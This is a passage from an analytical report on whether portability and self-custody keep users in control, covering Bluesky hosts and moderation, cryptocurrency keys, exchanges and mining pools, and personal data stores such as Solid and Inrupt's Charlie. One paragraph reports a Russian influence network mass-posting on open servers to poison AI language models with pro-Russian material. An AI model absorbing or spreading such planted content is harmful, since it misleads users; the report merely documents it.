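Blacksky started with feeds and moderation for Black users and now also runs its own hosting, relay and app. Its main hosting domain is only for members of that community, but anyone may join its other two. Eurosky is part of a Dutch nonprofit, Stichting Modal, and rents its machines from European cloud companies. It also has its own app, mu, according to Eurosky's *The social internet, rebuilt in Europe*. Northsky, a worker-owned cooperative in Canada that serves marginalized people, had 1,588 accounts on PDS MOOver's list in October 2026.

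Eurosky has attracted the most movers, at 14,717. One was Waag Futurelab, an Amsterdam research institute, which explained in *Why we moved our Bluesky data to Eurosky* that it wanted more digital autonomy as big technology platforms gained power. That reason applies to any large American company, however well it behaves.

Around mid-2025, *Bluesky Report* noted that the first users had begun to combine an outside PDS, relay, app server and app, so that none of the machines carrying their posts belonged to Bluesky. Most of these users would still have depended on Bluesky's identity directory. An account can avoid the directory by tying its identifier to a web domain, but existing accounts can't switch to that method. Rob found only 73 active accounts that used it. Bluesky was still running the directory in September 2026, about a year after announcing plans to hand it over.

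Someone who moves from Bluesky to a hobbyist's server still has to trust an operator, possibly one with less to lose. Åberg Kultalahti (2026), in *Who Actually Owns Your ATProto Identity?*, points out that whoever runs a PDS holds the keys that sign its users' posts. A dishonest host could post as Ana in every app that uses her account, including Tangled, where programmers store code, and nobody could tell from the signature. A recovery key would help her take the account away from the host, but it wouldn't prevent impersonation in the meantime.

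Rob's census also shows how few people could leave if their host refused to help. Of the active accounts, 1,489 (0.036 percent) had strong control of their own identity, and 997 of those were alone on a server, presumably their own. Of the nearly 4.1 million accounts on Bluesky's servers, 157 (about one in 26,000) had their own recovery key, which the protocol calls a rotation key. Even those users would need a recent backup of their data to leave without the host's help.

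Lack of skill can't be the whole explanation. Where We're At's *2026 Atmosphere Report* (2026) surveyed 252 people, mostly developers who build on the protocol. Nearly half ran a PDS, yet 40 percent kept their own account with Bluesky. According to the report, a surprising number of respondents didn't know about rotation keys.

Backups should become less of a problem. Relays kept a complete copy of everyone's public data until a 2025 protocol change let them check new posts without one. This made relays much cheaper to run, but if a PDS disappeared, its users' data could now be lost too. In March 2026 fig, an independent developer, announced Hubble, a public mirror from which people could download their records after losing a host. It would not store images, videos or private data such as bookmarks. Because every record is signed with the account's key, anyone could check that the mirror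 had not altered it.

Bluesky is funding Hubble with a $20,000 grant that covers development and a year of operation. It has also promised to take over the service if fig can't sustain it, and other people can run the open-source code too. But users would most need the mirror if Bluesky turned hostile, and it might not keep its promise then.

### Moderation rewards size

Anyone who opens a server to the public has to deal with spam, harassment and illegal material. Bluesky's default moderation service applied 18.3 million labels in 2025. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* found that the service took a median of 7.1 seconds to label porn, which implies automation, but 8.4 days to label a post "rude". The researchers agreed with 83.7 percent of the labels they checked, but in a random sample of 1,000 posts, they judged 4.5 times as many to be harmful as the service had labeled.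 If a company with paid moderators misses this much, volunteers with a few spare hours are unlikely to do better on a busy public server.

Attackers look for the weakest hosts. IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (December 5, 2026) warned about a Russian state influence network that had spent more than a year creating accounts on ActivityPub servers. In November, the network turned to personal data servers (PDSes) that let anyone register and might be unmonitored. It publishes thousands of copies of the same post, hoping to flood AI language models with pro-Russian material. A small host can defend itself by requiring invitations, as Northsky does, but that also keeps out honest people who want to leave Bluesky.

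The volunteers who run Mastodon servers save work by sharing blocklists. Someone compiles a list of servers known for spam or abuse, and other operators import it instead of investigating each server. The compilers gain some of the power that email's spam filters give to Google and Microsoft, since a server on a popular list loses contact with many others at once. But operators can override an entry or drop the list, and no single list controls access to most of Mastodon's users.

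A server-wide block also cuts off everyone on that server, including people who did nothing wrong. Other operators will hesitate to block mastodon.social, because their own users would lose so many contacts. A newcomer who wants to avoid being cut off is therefore safer on a big server. Bluesky's labels are more precise, since they can apply to one post or one account. But Bluesky's own labeling service is on by default, while others reach only the users who subscribe to them.

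### Mississippi and the cost of obeying the law

A Mississippi law requires social networks to verify every user's age and get parental consent for minors, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. In August 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to suspend it, and Bluesky responded by blocking its app in the state. The company said its small team lacked the resources to build what the law required, and it objected to collecting sensitive information from all users.

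The block applied only to Bluesky's app, so people in Mississippi could use the same accounts through other apps without moving to a new host. Blacksky even advertises in its migration guide that its web app "gets you around age verification and geolocation restrictions". But a service that lets people avoid the checks may itself be breaking the law, which carries fines of up to $10,000 per violation, so small services may be safe only as long as officials don't enforce it against them.

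No company could block users in a state from the whole Mastodon network, which Mastodon's founder, Eugen Rochko, presented as an advantage. Each server's operator had to decide what to do about the law. The nonprofit that develops Mastodon said it had no means of verifying ages.

Suppose legal advice and an age-checking system cost $20,000 a year. That would be $40 per user for a server with 500 users, but only a fifth of a cent per user for Bluesky, whose app has about 10 million monthly users. Real costs would rise with the number of users, but much of the work is the same for a tiny server as for a huge one. If states enforced such laws against every host, many small ones would probably close or hand their users over to a larger operator.

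Size also makes an operator useful to governments. Bluesky runs labeling services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil. They apply to anyone who connects from those countries, and users can't adjust them. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* found that the Turkish one had hidden 25 accounts and six posts. The numbers are small, but a single request to Bluesky can hide an account from nearly all of the network's users in a country. Here too, other apps don't have to apply the labels.

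### Has the threat of leaving restrained anyone?

People who are unhappy with Bluesky mostly seem to stop using it rather than move to another host. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky's Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) cites an estimate that its mobile app had 10.4 million monthly users in June 2026, down 27.2 percent in a year. The app lost about 3.9 million users, nearly 180 times the number of recorded moves to other hosts. Outside estimates of app use are rough, but no plausible error could explain so large a difference. Bluesky's managers have good reason to worry about people quitting, but so do the managers of X and Facebook, whose users can't take their accounts with them.

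It is hard to find a decision that Bluesky reversed because its users were changing hosts. The company publishes its moderation labels, allows rival apps and is paying for Hubble. Fear of losing accounts could explain this behavior, but principle explains it at least as well, since Bluesky's developers committed to an open network before users had anywhere else to go.

Twitter users left after its operator changed the service in ways they hated, but X kept adding restrictions. This is only weak evidence against the exit view, because users who left Twitter had to leave their contacts behind. On average, only 6 percent of the people each migrant followed also moved to Mastodon. Bluesky's portable accounts would allow a fairer test, but Bluesky has not yet treated its users badly enough to provide one.

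The Mississippi block is the best evidence in favor of the exit view. Users who disliked Bluesky's decision could get around it by using another app, and they kept their accounts and followers. When a restriction exists only in Bluesky's app, a second working app matters more than a second host. A choice of hosts matters more if Bluesky deletes an account or refuses to release it, and very few users have prepared for that.

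On Mastodon, the usual danger is that the volunteer running a server quits. The freedom to move helps people whose server closes with some notice, though they still lose their posts. That freedom does less to explain why Mastodon stayed fairly spread out, since its users began on many servers while nearly all of Bluesky's began on one. If Bluesky assigned newcomers evenly among ten independent hosts, the HHI for new accounts would be 1,000 even if nobody moved. At the current rate, each host would receive about 63,000 people a month, more than Blacksky has in total, and would need moderators and lawyers for all of them.

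## Does holding your own keys keep you in control? Self-custody in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency was designed to let people hold their own keys, whereas hardly anyone on Bluesky holds a key that would let them leave a hostile host. Nobody can move a person's coins without the key, so someone who keeps their own can refuse an exchange or a bank outright. If self-custody doesn't keep people in control, weaker arrangements seem unlikely to.

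### What the key does

A private key is a very large random number. The owner's software, called a wallet, uses it to calculate a public address that anyone can send coins to, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the address to the key. When Ana pays Ben, her wallet writes a transaction with his address and the amount, then signs it with her key. Computers across the network check the signature before they accept the payment. The coins exist as entries in the shared ledger, so the wallet stores only keys.

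Most wallets derive all their keys from one random number, which they show the owner as a recovery phrase of 12 or 24 words. A 12-word phrase encodes one of 2^128 possible numbers. Anyone who types the phrase into another wallet controls the coins, so the owner can replace a broken device or switch wallet companies without anyone's help.

Self-custody protects a user if an exchange goes bankrupt, closes her account or stops withdrawals. It doesn't protect her if she loses her recovery phrase, shows it to a thief or signs a payment she misunderstood, because no operator can undo the mistake.

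Many people have lost their keys. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated in 2017 that between 2.78 million and 3.79 million bitcoins were permanently lost, which would be 14 to 19 percent of the bitcoins in existence today. That includes roughly a million that Bitcoin's inventor probably mined and never spent. The estimate also depends on how long coins have gone unmoved, so it may count coins as lost when their owner is still holding them. In July 2025 an early investor sold more than 80,000 bitcoins that had not moved in 14 years.

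### Who holds the keys now

BitcoinTreasuries, a website that tracks large holders, listed 4.22 million bitcoins across five categories as of October 26, 2026, when about 20.1 million existed (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin (BTC) Tracker Puts Five-Category Holdings at 4.22 Million*, 2026).

| Holder | Bitcoins | Share of all bitcoins |
|---|---|---|
| Funds and exchanges | 1,615,524 | 8.0% |
| Public companies | 1,296,085 | 6.4% |
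| Governments | 645,609 | 3.2% |
| Decentralized finance and other | 374,559 | 1.9% |
| Private companies | 284,652 | 1.4% |

The first row leaves out most of the coins on exchanges. Three American funds account for 1,126,701 of its bitcoins, which leaves fewer than half a million for all exchanges and other funds. Analysts who label exchanges' addresses estimate that exchanges held roughly 2.5 to 3 million in 2025. The fund data may also be out of date, because EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Tracker Ranks Strategy First Among Public Companies at 850,364* (2026) reports that the tracker listed exactly the same total for that row two weeks later.

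Subtracting the tracked coins, the lost ones and the exchange balances leaves very roughly 9 to 11 million bitcoins that people might hold with their own keys. The true number is lower, since some of these coins must sit with custodians (firms that keep keys for others) whose addresses nobody has identified. Self-custody may still be the most common arrangement by number of coins, but probably not by number of people, because the largest exchange, Binance, alone claims more than 335 million users.

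Investors in exchange-traded funds (ETFs) are the furthest from holding their own keys. A fund buys bitcoin and sells shares that follow its price, which investors can hold in an ordinary brokerage or retirement account. An exchange customer can ask to withdraw coins to a wallet, but an ordinary ETF investor who wants coins would have to sell the shares, perhaps pay tax on the gain, and buy bitcoin elsewhere.

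BlackRock's iShares Bitcoin Trust held 811,115 bitcoins, half of everything in the table's first row. Fidelity's fund held 184,058 and Grayscale's 131,528. These three alone give the row an HHI of at least 2,700, well into the highly concentrated range. Big institutions hold only a minority of the funds' shares. Investment managers large enough that they must report their holdings to American regulators had 356,491 bitcoins in these and similar funds at the end of September, according to CoinLab's *Institutions hold a record 356,491 BTC in spot Bitcoin ETFs* (2026), less than a third of what the three largest funds held.

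Custody is even more concentrated, because competing funds hire the same custodian. When American regulators approved the first funds of this kind in January 2024, eight of the eleven used Coinbase, including BlackRock's and Grayscale's. Fidelity used its own subsidiary. BlackRock has since added a second custodian, but if Coinbase still holds nearly all of BlackRock's and Grayscale's coins, it has the keys to about 84 percent of the bitcoin in the three largest funds.

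### What people did when exchanges failed

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, stopped withdrawals in February 2014 and soon reported about 850,000 bitcoins missing. It later found 200,000 of them in an old wallet, but creditors got no bitcoin back until 2024. Advocates of self-custody had a lasting slogan, "not your keys, not your coins", but exchanges kept growing.

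FTX collapsed in November 2022 after passing customers' money to its founder's trading firm. This time many customers of other exchanges responded by withdrawing their bitcoin, at close to a record rate, and makers of hardware wallets, small devices that keep keys offline, reported record sales. FTX's customers learned that they had owned a claim on a company, not coins. The bankruptcy plan valued that claim in dollars at the price on the day FTX filed. When the first payments went out in February 2025, a bitcoin cost more than $90,000, but small creditors received about $20,000 for each one their accounts had shown.

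At the end of October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, possibly the largest heist ever. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance froze withdrawals for more than two days. According to CBS News' *Binance customers withdraw more than $4.6 billion after crypto heist* (2026), customers withdrew more than $4.6 billion soon after the exchange reopened them and deposited just over $1 billion. The net outflow was 2.1 percent of the exchange's $171 billion in assets. A day later, net outflows had reached $4.72 billion, or about 3 percent, according to AsiaOne's *Binance clients pull $6b after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026). In 2022, Binance lost about $6 billion to withdrawals in 72 hours because a different exchange had failed.

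Some customers had little left to withdraw because they had already moved most of their money off exchanges after FTX collapsed. Ryan Tan, a Binance customer, told Reuters that he had kept most of his money in his own wallet since 2022 and was in no hurry to move the rest. Others may have moved their money to competitors. OKX, Gate and Bybit took in about $407 million in one day, though nobody knows how much of that came from Binance.

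Binance promised to cover the whole loss and said it had already raised $6 billion to do so. This fits the exit argument, which holds that an exchange has to cover its customers' losses if they can leave within minutes. But the customers could not leave during the two days when they had the most reason to. Most of those who did withdraw took out USDT, a dollar token that its issuer, Tether, can freeze, so they now depended on Tether instead of Binance.

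### When the key itself was weak

Three months earlier, thieves had robbed people who followed the advice to hold their own keys. Coldcard is a hardware wallet popular with cautious, long-standing bitcoin owners. From March 2021, a software error made it create new recovery phrases with a weak random-number generator instead of the proper one in the hardware. On older models, a phrase had only about 40 bits of randomness instead of 128, according to CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026), which summarizes the account by Coinkite, the manufacturer.

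Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion phrases. A machine testing a million per second would try them all in 13 days, but trying every full-strength phrase would take it far longer than the age of the universe. The thieves recreated the keys on their own computers, without touching the owners' devices, and took 1,778.84 bitcoins, worth at least $100 million, from more than 8,600 addresses.

Coldcard's code was open to inspection, but at least 15 independent reviews over five years missed the flaw. Coinkite shipped a fix two days after the thefts began, but it couldn't repair existing phrases, so owners had to create new ones and move their coins. Those who had made a phrase from more than 50 rolls of a fair die were safe from this flaw, but few people do this. By late November Coinkite had announced no decision on compensation, so careful people who kept their own keys had fared worse than Binance's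 customers.

In *Why the latest Bitcoin hack hurt more than most*, Roberts (2026) blames one negligent manufacturer rather than Bitcoin, and notes that Coldcard had less than 2 percent of the hardware wallet market. He likes the idea of self-custody and has tried hardware wallets, but he found it easier to leave his own modest holdings on an exchange. He says he might move some bitcoin to a device if politics or the economy got dramatically worse. Marlinspike similarly remarked that people might run servers if a host behaved badly enough. Waiting to withdraw bitcoin is risky, however, because exchanges tend to stop withdrawals just when conditions get that bad.

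### What a key holder still depends on

**Wallet software.** The companies whose data made Marlinspike's NFT vanish from his wallet can affect payments too, because most wallets also send transactions through a company's servers. MetaMask, for example, uses Infura by default, and both have the same owner. In March 2022, Infura mistakenly cut off users in Venezuela while changing its settings to comply with new sanctions. Those users still owned their coins, and anyone who knew how could connect their wallet to another provider.

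A worse danger is that people can't read what they sign. In February 2025, staff at Bybit used the exchange's own keys to approve what looked like a routine transfer. Hackers had altered the wallet software's web page, and signing the transfer let them take about $1.5 billion.

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem, usually for one dollar. The two largest, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, made up more than 80 percent of the market in 2025. The program that records USDC balances includes a list of blocked addresses. Once Circle adds an address to the list, the program rejects every transfer from it, even if the holder signs it with the correct key.

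The Binance thieves had the keys to everything they took, but about half of it was in stablecoins, and the issuers froze that half. Circle alone froze more than $1.1 billion. The thieves still control about $3.28 billion, mostly in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. Most people will be glad of these freezes, but Circle or a government could use the same blacklist against anyone.

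An issuer's financial problems can also affect holders it has never blacklisted. Circle, which issues USDC, had some of its reserves at Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed in March 2023. USDC briefly traded below 90 cents, and holders redeemed about $7 billion in a week.

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward. Success is mostly luck, so small miners join mining pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. A miner with a thousandth of one percent of the network's power would find a block alone about once every two years, while a pool can pay them every day. *Rethinking Collaborative Trust for Verifiably Decentralized Blockchain Systems* (Zhang and Bojja Venkatakrishnan, 2026) treats this wish for steadier income as a familiar example of how blockchains centralize.

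The operator of a mining pool usually decides which transactions go into the pool's blocks. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the four largest pools routinely controlled more than half of Bitcoin's mining power. In 2025 the two largest, Foundry USA and AntPool, together mined close to half of all blocks. Thousands of separate miners belonged to those two pools, which is why Maleki and colleagues warn that the visible number of participants can hide who is in control.

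Miners can change pools quickly. In June 2014, many left a pool called GHash.io after it passed half of Bitcoin's mining power, and the pool promised to stay below 40 percent.

**Staking services.** Ethereum replaced mining with staking, in which people pledge coins for the right to approve blocks and can lose some if they cheat. Running a validator, which approves the blocks, takes at least 32 ether and a computer that stays online. Staking services accept smaller amounts and do the technical work. The largest, Lido, had about 30 percent of all staked ether in 2023, close to the one-third share that could stall the network. By 2025 its share had fallen to about a quarter.

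When an Ethereum validator's turn comes to add a block, it usually sells the space to a builder, a specialist who chooses the transactions and arranges them to profit from their order. The sale can raise a validator's rewards by over 60 percent, so refusing is expensive. In October 2024, two builders, Beaverbuild and Titan, assembled nearly nine in ten blocks.

When most block producers refuse a transaction, it is usually delayed rather than blocked. After the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a privacy service, in August 2022, many of the companies that pass blocks from builders to validators began leaving out its transactions. At the peak that November, about 79 percent of Ethereum's blocks came through companies that did this. A transaction with a 21 percent chance of getting into each block waits an average of about 4.8 blocks (1/0.21), which is just under a minute on Ethereum.

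Pools with over half of Bitcoin's mining power could block Ana's payment entirely, not just delay it, by ignoring every block that contained it. She would still have her key, and nobody could take her coins, but she couldn't spend them.

### Are these systems becoming more decentralized?

Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, found that these ecosystems are mostly becoming more decentralized. The study followed seven blockchains (Bitcoin, Ethereum, BNB, Solana, Tron, TON and Ronin) and the services around them for up to 15 years. For each function, it listed the operators and their daily or monthly shares of the work, then calculated the Shannon index in bits, using base-2 logarithms. Raising 2 to that number gives the equivalent number of operators with equal shares, so 3 bits correspond to eight operators.

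Ju and colleagues prefer this index to the Nakamoto coefficient, which excludes everyone outside the controlling group, and to the Gini coefficient, which is zero for a single monopolist because there is no one else to compare them with.

| Function | Unit counted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Producing blocks | Blocks or rewards | More spread out on most blockchains, less on Bitcoin since late 2021 |
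| Writing the main software | Code changes | More spread out at first, less since mid-2020 on Bitcoin and since 2022 on others |
| Exchanges | Trading volume | No lasting trend, equivalent to about 5 to 11 equal exchanges |
| Decentralized finance | Value deposited | Rapid spread, then level since late 2021 |
| Voting on finance protocols | Voting tokens | Settled quickly at about 8 to 23 equal holders |
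| NFT marketplaces | Trading volume | Near-monopoly until 2022, then real competition, with some return to concentration |

The NFT row shows a better outcome for key holders than Marlinspike's experience suggested. Before 2022, trading was about as concentrated as if there had been 1.2 equal marketplaces, and OpenSea had most of it. Then a rival called Blur opened, and at the peak of their competition trading was as spread out as if there had been about 5 equal marketplaces. People who held their own NFTs could list them on Blur without OpenSea's permission. Trading in interchangeable tokens spread across marketplaces even more easily. Ju and colleagues suggest that traders can quickly compare prices for these tokens and switch marketplaces, whereas people looking for a particular kind of NFT are tied to the marketplace where others sell it.

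The improvement in block production deserves more caution. Block production on Ronin and BNB became more spread out in sudden steps, when whoever controlled admission let in more validators. In March 2022, hackers stole more than $625 million from Ronin by gaining control of five of its validators through a single weakness. The study counts most pools as one operator each, which makes sense for control over transactions, but it can't detect one owner behind several addresses, so its figures are an upper limit on the real spread. On Ethereum, it traced builders' payments to the validators who received them, so it measures who had the right to propose each block. The result would be the same if two builders dominated the market.

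The study also doesn't cover who holds the keys. Trading could be spread evenly over eleven exchanges even if every customer left their coins with an exchange.

### A veto and what it leaves out

If a key is well made and stays secret, no one else can move its owner's bitcoin or ether. Ordinary users had nothing as strong in any of the earlier cases in this report. Google can close a Gmail account and Bluesky can refuse to release one, but Binance can't touch coins that a customer has already withdrawn. Owners still depend on other people to get a payment into a block, sell for a fair price and choose the rules.

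Key holders have sometimes won disputes over Bitcoin's rules. In 2017 companies and pools with more than 80 percent of Bitcoin's mining power agreed to double the size of its blocks, then gave up that November when many users refused to run the new software. Those users had power because they ran their own copies of the program that checks blocks, while someone who only holds a key accepts whatever version their wallet company runs. Refusing a change is also much easier than making one. Roberts notes that when a dissenting group of Bitcoin developers launched stricter rules against "spam" in the summer of 2026, their separate chain stopped after two blocks.

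Marlinspike's explanation fits the loss of custody best. Nobody forced people to use exchanges or ETFs, and many stayed after a $6.3 billion theft because holding their own keys was inconvenient and had its own risks. His explanation also fits wallets' reliance on a few data companies, which is less harmful because users can switch without moving their coins.

Everyone using a cryptocurrency has to agree on one set of shared rules, as Nottingham and Schneider would expect. Stablecoins also depend on a single answer, because a dollar token is worth a dollar only while its issuer agrees to pay. Having a thousand wallet companies would not weaken Tether's power to freeze its tokens. Neither account explains mining pools and block builders well. Miners and validators handed over the choice of transactions in return for steadier income or higher rewards, and most of them could take it back tomorrow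 at a cost.

Deliberate closure, which Doctorow and Wu emphasize, explains the least about recentralization in self-custody. An exchange can suspend withdrawals and a fund can decline to hand out coins, but no company has stopped people from taking a recovery phrase to a competitor's wallet. The phrase follows a published standard that most wallets support and that competitors can use without permission.

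## Does owning your data give you bargaining power? Personal data stores

A bitcoin owner can refuse to give an exchange her coins, because a coin can't be in two places at once. Personal data stores are meant to give people similar control over their shopping histories, health records and photos. Companies would have to ask people for their data, so people could set conditions. But unlike email, social networks and cryptocurrency, personal data stores mostly failed to attract users, so the companies that already held people's data kept it.

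### How a store works

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, leads the best-known attempt, a standard called Solid. His company Inrupt, which sells services built on it, launched in 2018 with the promise that people would choose where to keep everything from their contacts to their fitness records, as The Next Web (2018) reported. Solid's name for a personal data store is a pod. Suppose Ana wants to use one with a running app:

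1. She gets a pod from a provider or runs one herself. Every item in it has its own web address.
2. She also has an identity, another web address, which tells apps where she logs in and where to find her pod.
3. The app sends her to log in, then asks to read her heart-rate records.
4. If she agrees, the pod's access rules now list the app beside those records.
5. The app reads the records in place and saves new runs to the pod, where a second app can use them if she lets it.

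If Ana withdraws her permission, the pod's server rejects the app's next request. Bluesky's PDS has a similar structure, but it holds mostly public posts, so users have little to withhold.

### A quarter century of attempts

In the late 1990s, companies called infomediaries offered to hold consumers' data and deal with marketers for them. One, AllAdvantage, paid people to let it monitor their browsing. *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues, 2012) recounts that nearly all the excitement faded within five years. It also notes that a 2010 white paper from Mydex, a British data store, repeated much of what Lumeria, a failed infomediary, had written a decade earlier.

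| Project | Began | Approach | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mydex | 2007, UK | Online store that organizations pay to connect to | Charging organizations fees in 2020 |
| Digi.me | 2009, UK | Gathers copies of a person's data from other services | Selling subscriptions and sharing app revenue in 2020 |
| openPDS | About 2012, MIT | Answers apps' questions about phone data without releasing the raw records | Research prototype |
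| Hub of All Things | 2013, UK universities | Private database for each person | Had become a company, Dataswift, by 2020 |
| Databox | 2016, UK universities | Box in the home that can run apps and send out only their results | Research prototype, which the BBC adapted in 2019 |
| Solid | 2016, MIT | Pods, as described above | First bundled set of specifications in 2026 |
| Athumi | 2022, Belgium | Public company offering Solid pods | Still operating in 2026 |

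*Personal information management systems* (Janssen, Cobbe and Singh, 2020) described personal data stores as a "nascent" technology with unclear business models. In 2023, *Improving Data Minimization through Decentralized Data Architectures* still called adoption "lackluster".

Solid had prestigious supporters. The BBC, Britain's National Health Service and NatWest Bank were early adopters of Inrupt's version for large organizations, according to ITPro's *Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee launches Solid privacy platform for enterprises*. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, has since taken over stewardship of the standard, according to Wright's *Solid* (2025).

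Athumi is probably the best test, because a government backed it. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, invested €20 million and wanted the company to break even by 2026, according to Computable. Athumi's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), describes the first live use of its pods, which began in May 2023. A job applicant could let the staffing company Randstad see a certified copy of a diploma for a particular application. Athumi made €289,387 in sales that year and lost €4.3 million, though it had barely started charging customers.

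Athumi has since grown, but its figures give little information about pods. *Sovereign Data Spaces* (De Vidts and Van Den Brande, 2026), by Athumi's chief executive and chief technology officer, reports 13,396 connected organizations and more than 23 million transactions, but not how many people use pods. One of their slides describes pods as "not a silver bullet". Athumi also runs conventional shared databases, including one that builders check for buried cables before they dig, which handled 283,229 requests in 2023.

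### Why so few people came

Most people didn't want a pod even when companies offered to run it for them, so the reluctance to run one that Marlinspike would expect doesn't fully explain why pods failed. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that such systems most often fail because nobody has an economic incentive to play the roles the design requires. A shop that already has records of Ana's purchases gains little by reading them from her pod. It would have to rewrite its software, and she could then cut off its access or show the same records to a competitor. Without shops and apps that use pods, Ana has no reason to get one either.

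Keeping data in separate stores also makes some services worse. Fraud detection, search and recommendations work better with data from many users. A central company can also spread the cost of hosting and security across its users.

More control also means more decisions. If Ana uses 40 apps and each asks for five kinds of data, she has 200 choices to make before any app changes its terms. Janssen and colleagues add that she would need to know what a company could infer from each item to choose well. They mention a promising remedy, in which civil society groups write ready-made settings that people can adopt. That would spare Ana most of the decisions, but she would have to trust the groups' judgment.

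Once an app has read Ana's data, it can keep a copy. Narayanan and colleagues point out that even someone who keeps everything at home, on hardware she trusts and with software that outsiders have audited, has no technical means of controlling what happens to data after she shares it. Databox and openPDS reduce this problem by releasing answers instead of records. This is enough for an app that needs to know whether Ana ran this week, but not for Randstad, which needs to see the diploma.

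Contracts can help a little. Mydex's terms restrict what companies may pass on to others, but Janssen and colleagues doubt that stores can reliably detect violations. A store might also hesitate to punish companies that pay it.

Much of Ana's data is also about other people. Her messages include Ben's replies, and a sensor in her home records her visitors. Ben and the visitors may have legal rights over that data, but only Ana can use the pod's controls.

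Janssen and colleagues think these stores would do little to shift power even if they became popular. Spreading the processing across users' devices, they write, "does not necessarily imply decentralising power". Many stores are designed to let a company run its app across a large number of them and combine the results. The company would then learn about a whole population, while each user could see only her own data.

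### What one refusal is worth

To test whether owning your data gives you bargaining power, suppose a social network has 100 million users and earns $60 a year from each, including $20 from using their personal data to choose advertisements. Ana, one of its users, values the service at $300 a year, and sharing her data bothers her as much as losing $50.

| What Ana does | Value to Ana | Revenue from Ana |
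|---|---|---|
| Shares her data and stays | $250 | $60 |
| Refuses and stays | $300 | $40 |
| Refuses and leaves | $0 | $0 |

A pod lets Ana refuse to share her data, but the company decides whether she can keep using the service if she does. If it makes her choose between sharing and leaving, she will share, because leaving would cost her $250. The company would rather earn $40 from her than nothing, but it doesn't need to compromise, because she won't leave. It also has a reason not to make exceptions, since giving everyone the same deal would cost it $2 billion a year.

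Even the $20 may be too high, because the company can guess much about Ana from people who resemble her, and her friends may have already uploaded her phone number. She would have much more bargaining power if she were one of 200 people with a rare disease and a drug company needed her records for a study.

Refusing to share data can count against a person. Narayanan and colleagues cite the legal scholar Scott Peppet on this effect, known as "unraveling". Suppose five drivers will cost an insurer $200, $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year. If the insurer knows nothing about them, it charges each the average, $600. It then offers a price based on driving records to anyone who shares their data. The two safest drivers accept, so the price for the other three rises to their average, $800. The $600 driver then shares too, the price rises to $900, and the $800 driver follows. The last driver still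 owns her data, but anyone can infer from her refusal that she costs the most to insure.

Refusing to share data can hurt a company if enough people do it at once. In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and it barred apps from shutting out those who declined. Most people declined. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Apple's customers could now refuse by pressing a button and still use the app. But this depended on Apple's control over which apps an iPhone can run, which Apple could also use against them.

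### Bargaining together

Members of a data union would bargain as a group. In a data trust, trustees with a legal duty to the members would manage their data rights for them. Ten million of the social network's users could threaten to leave together unless the company let them stay without sharing their data. If the company believed them, it should agree, because it would lose $600 million a year if they left but only $200 million if they stayed on those terms.

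It may not, because each member would still lose $250 a year by leaving and could return at any time. A short strike is more believable, because staying away for a week would cost each member about $5 and the company about $11.5 million.

Data unions have no equivalent of the laws that, in many countries, protect strikers and make employers negotiate with labor unions. The European Union's Data Governance Act regulates organizations that pass data between people and companies, and the Dutch regulator ACM (2026) registered a data-vault foundation under it in July 2026. Registration may make such an organization easier to trust, but companies still don't have to bargain with it.

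The right to data portability under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) helps people fill a pod, but Janssen and colleagues explain that it covers only data the person provided, and only if the company relied on consent or a contract to use it. People can often get more by requesting access to their data, but the company doesn't have to supply it in a form that another program can read.

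Portability alone doesn't make the company delete its own copy, so it gives Ana little direct bargaining power. It can still help her by making a competitor more useful. If moving her data made a rival service worth $270 a year to her, she would rather leave than share her data for $250, and her threat would become believable. As the exit view predicts, her bargaining power would come more from having a good alternative than from owning the data.

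The law can also give people what the second row of the table describes. In November 2023, Meta told its European users to accept personalized advertising or pay a monthly fee. The European Commission found that this violated the DMA and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. Meta later agreed to offer a free option, from January 2026, with advertising that is less personalized. Ana would benefit from this option whether or not she had a pod.

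### A memory for a personal AI

Narayanan and colleagues advised developers to offer people something besides privacy, because few people choose a product for privacy alone. Promoters of personal data stores now think AI gives people another reason to use them, since a personal agent needs to keep information about its user and a data store could hold it.

In *Charlie works for Bob* (2017), written before ChatGPT existed, Berners-Lee imagined a man who gives an AI called Charlie far more data than he would give Alexa or Siri, because Charlie works for him. In 2023, Berners-Lee told *Fortune* that Charlie would legally work for its user, much as a lawyer does.

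Inrupt's *Charlie Makes an Appearance* (2026) explains how Charlie, which the company is now building, handles a user's question. Charlie finds the relevant data in her vault (the company's current word for a pod), removes details that identify her, slightly alters the rest, and sends the result to an AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude (New Vision, *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web*, 2026). Slightly altered figures should do little harm if the user wants advice on a household budget, but they could be dangerous if she asks about the dose of a medicine.

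Charlie may also give companies the incentive that earlier stores didn't. Inrupt warns banks that when customers connect their accounts to ChatGPT, OpenAI gets the interaction data and the bank becomes "a ledger, not a relationship partner". A bank that fears this has a reason to pay for Charlie. The bank would also run the vault, which Inrupt describes as both "bank managed" and "consumer-controlled". Inrupt says it can't see the data and that access requires the customer's consent. But a customer in a dispute with her bank would need to move her AI's memory out of the bank's vault, and Solid's open standard would help only if the bank couldn't block the move. According to Inrupt's *Meet Charlie*, the public will get Charlie through organizations like banks, and in June 2026 Inrupt was still looking for partners and early testers.

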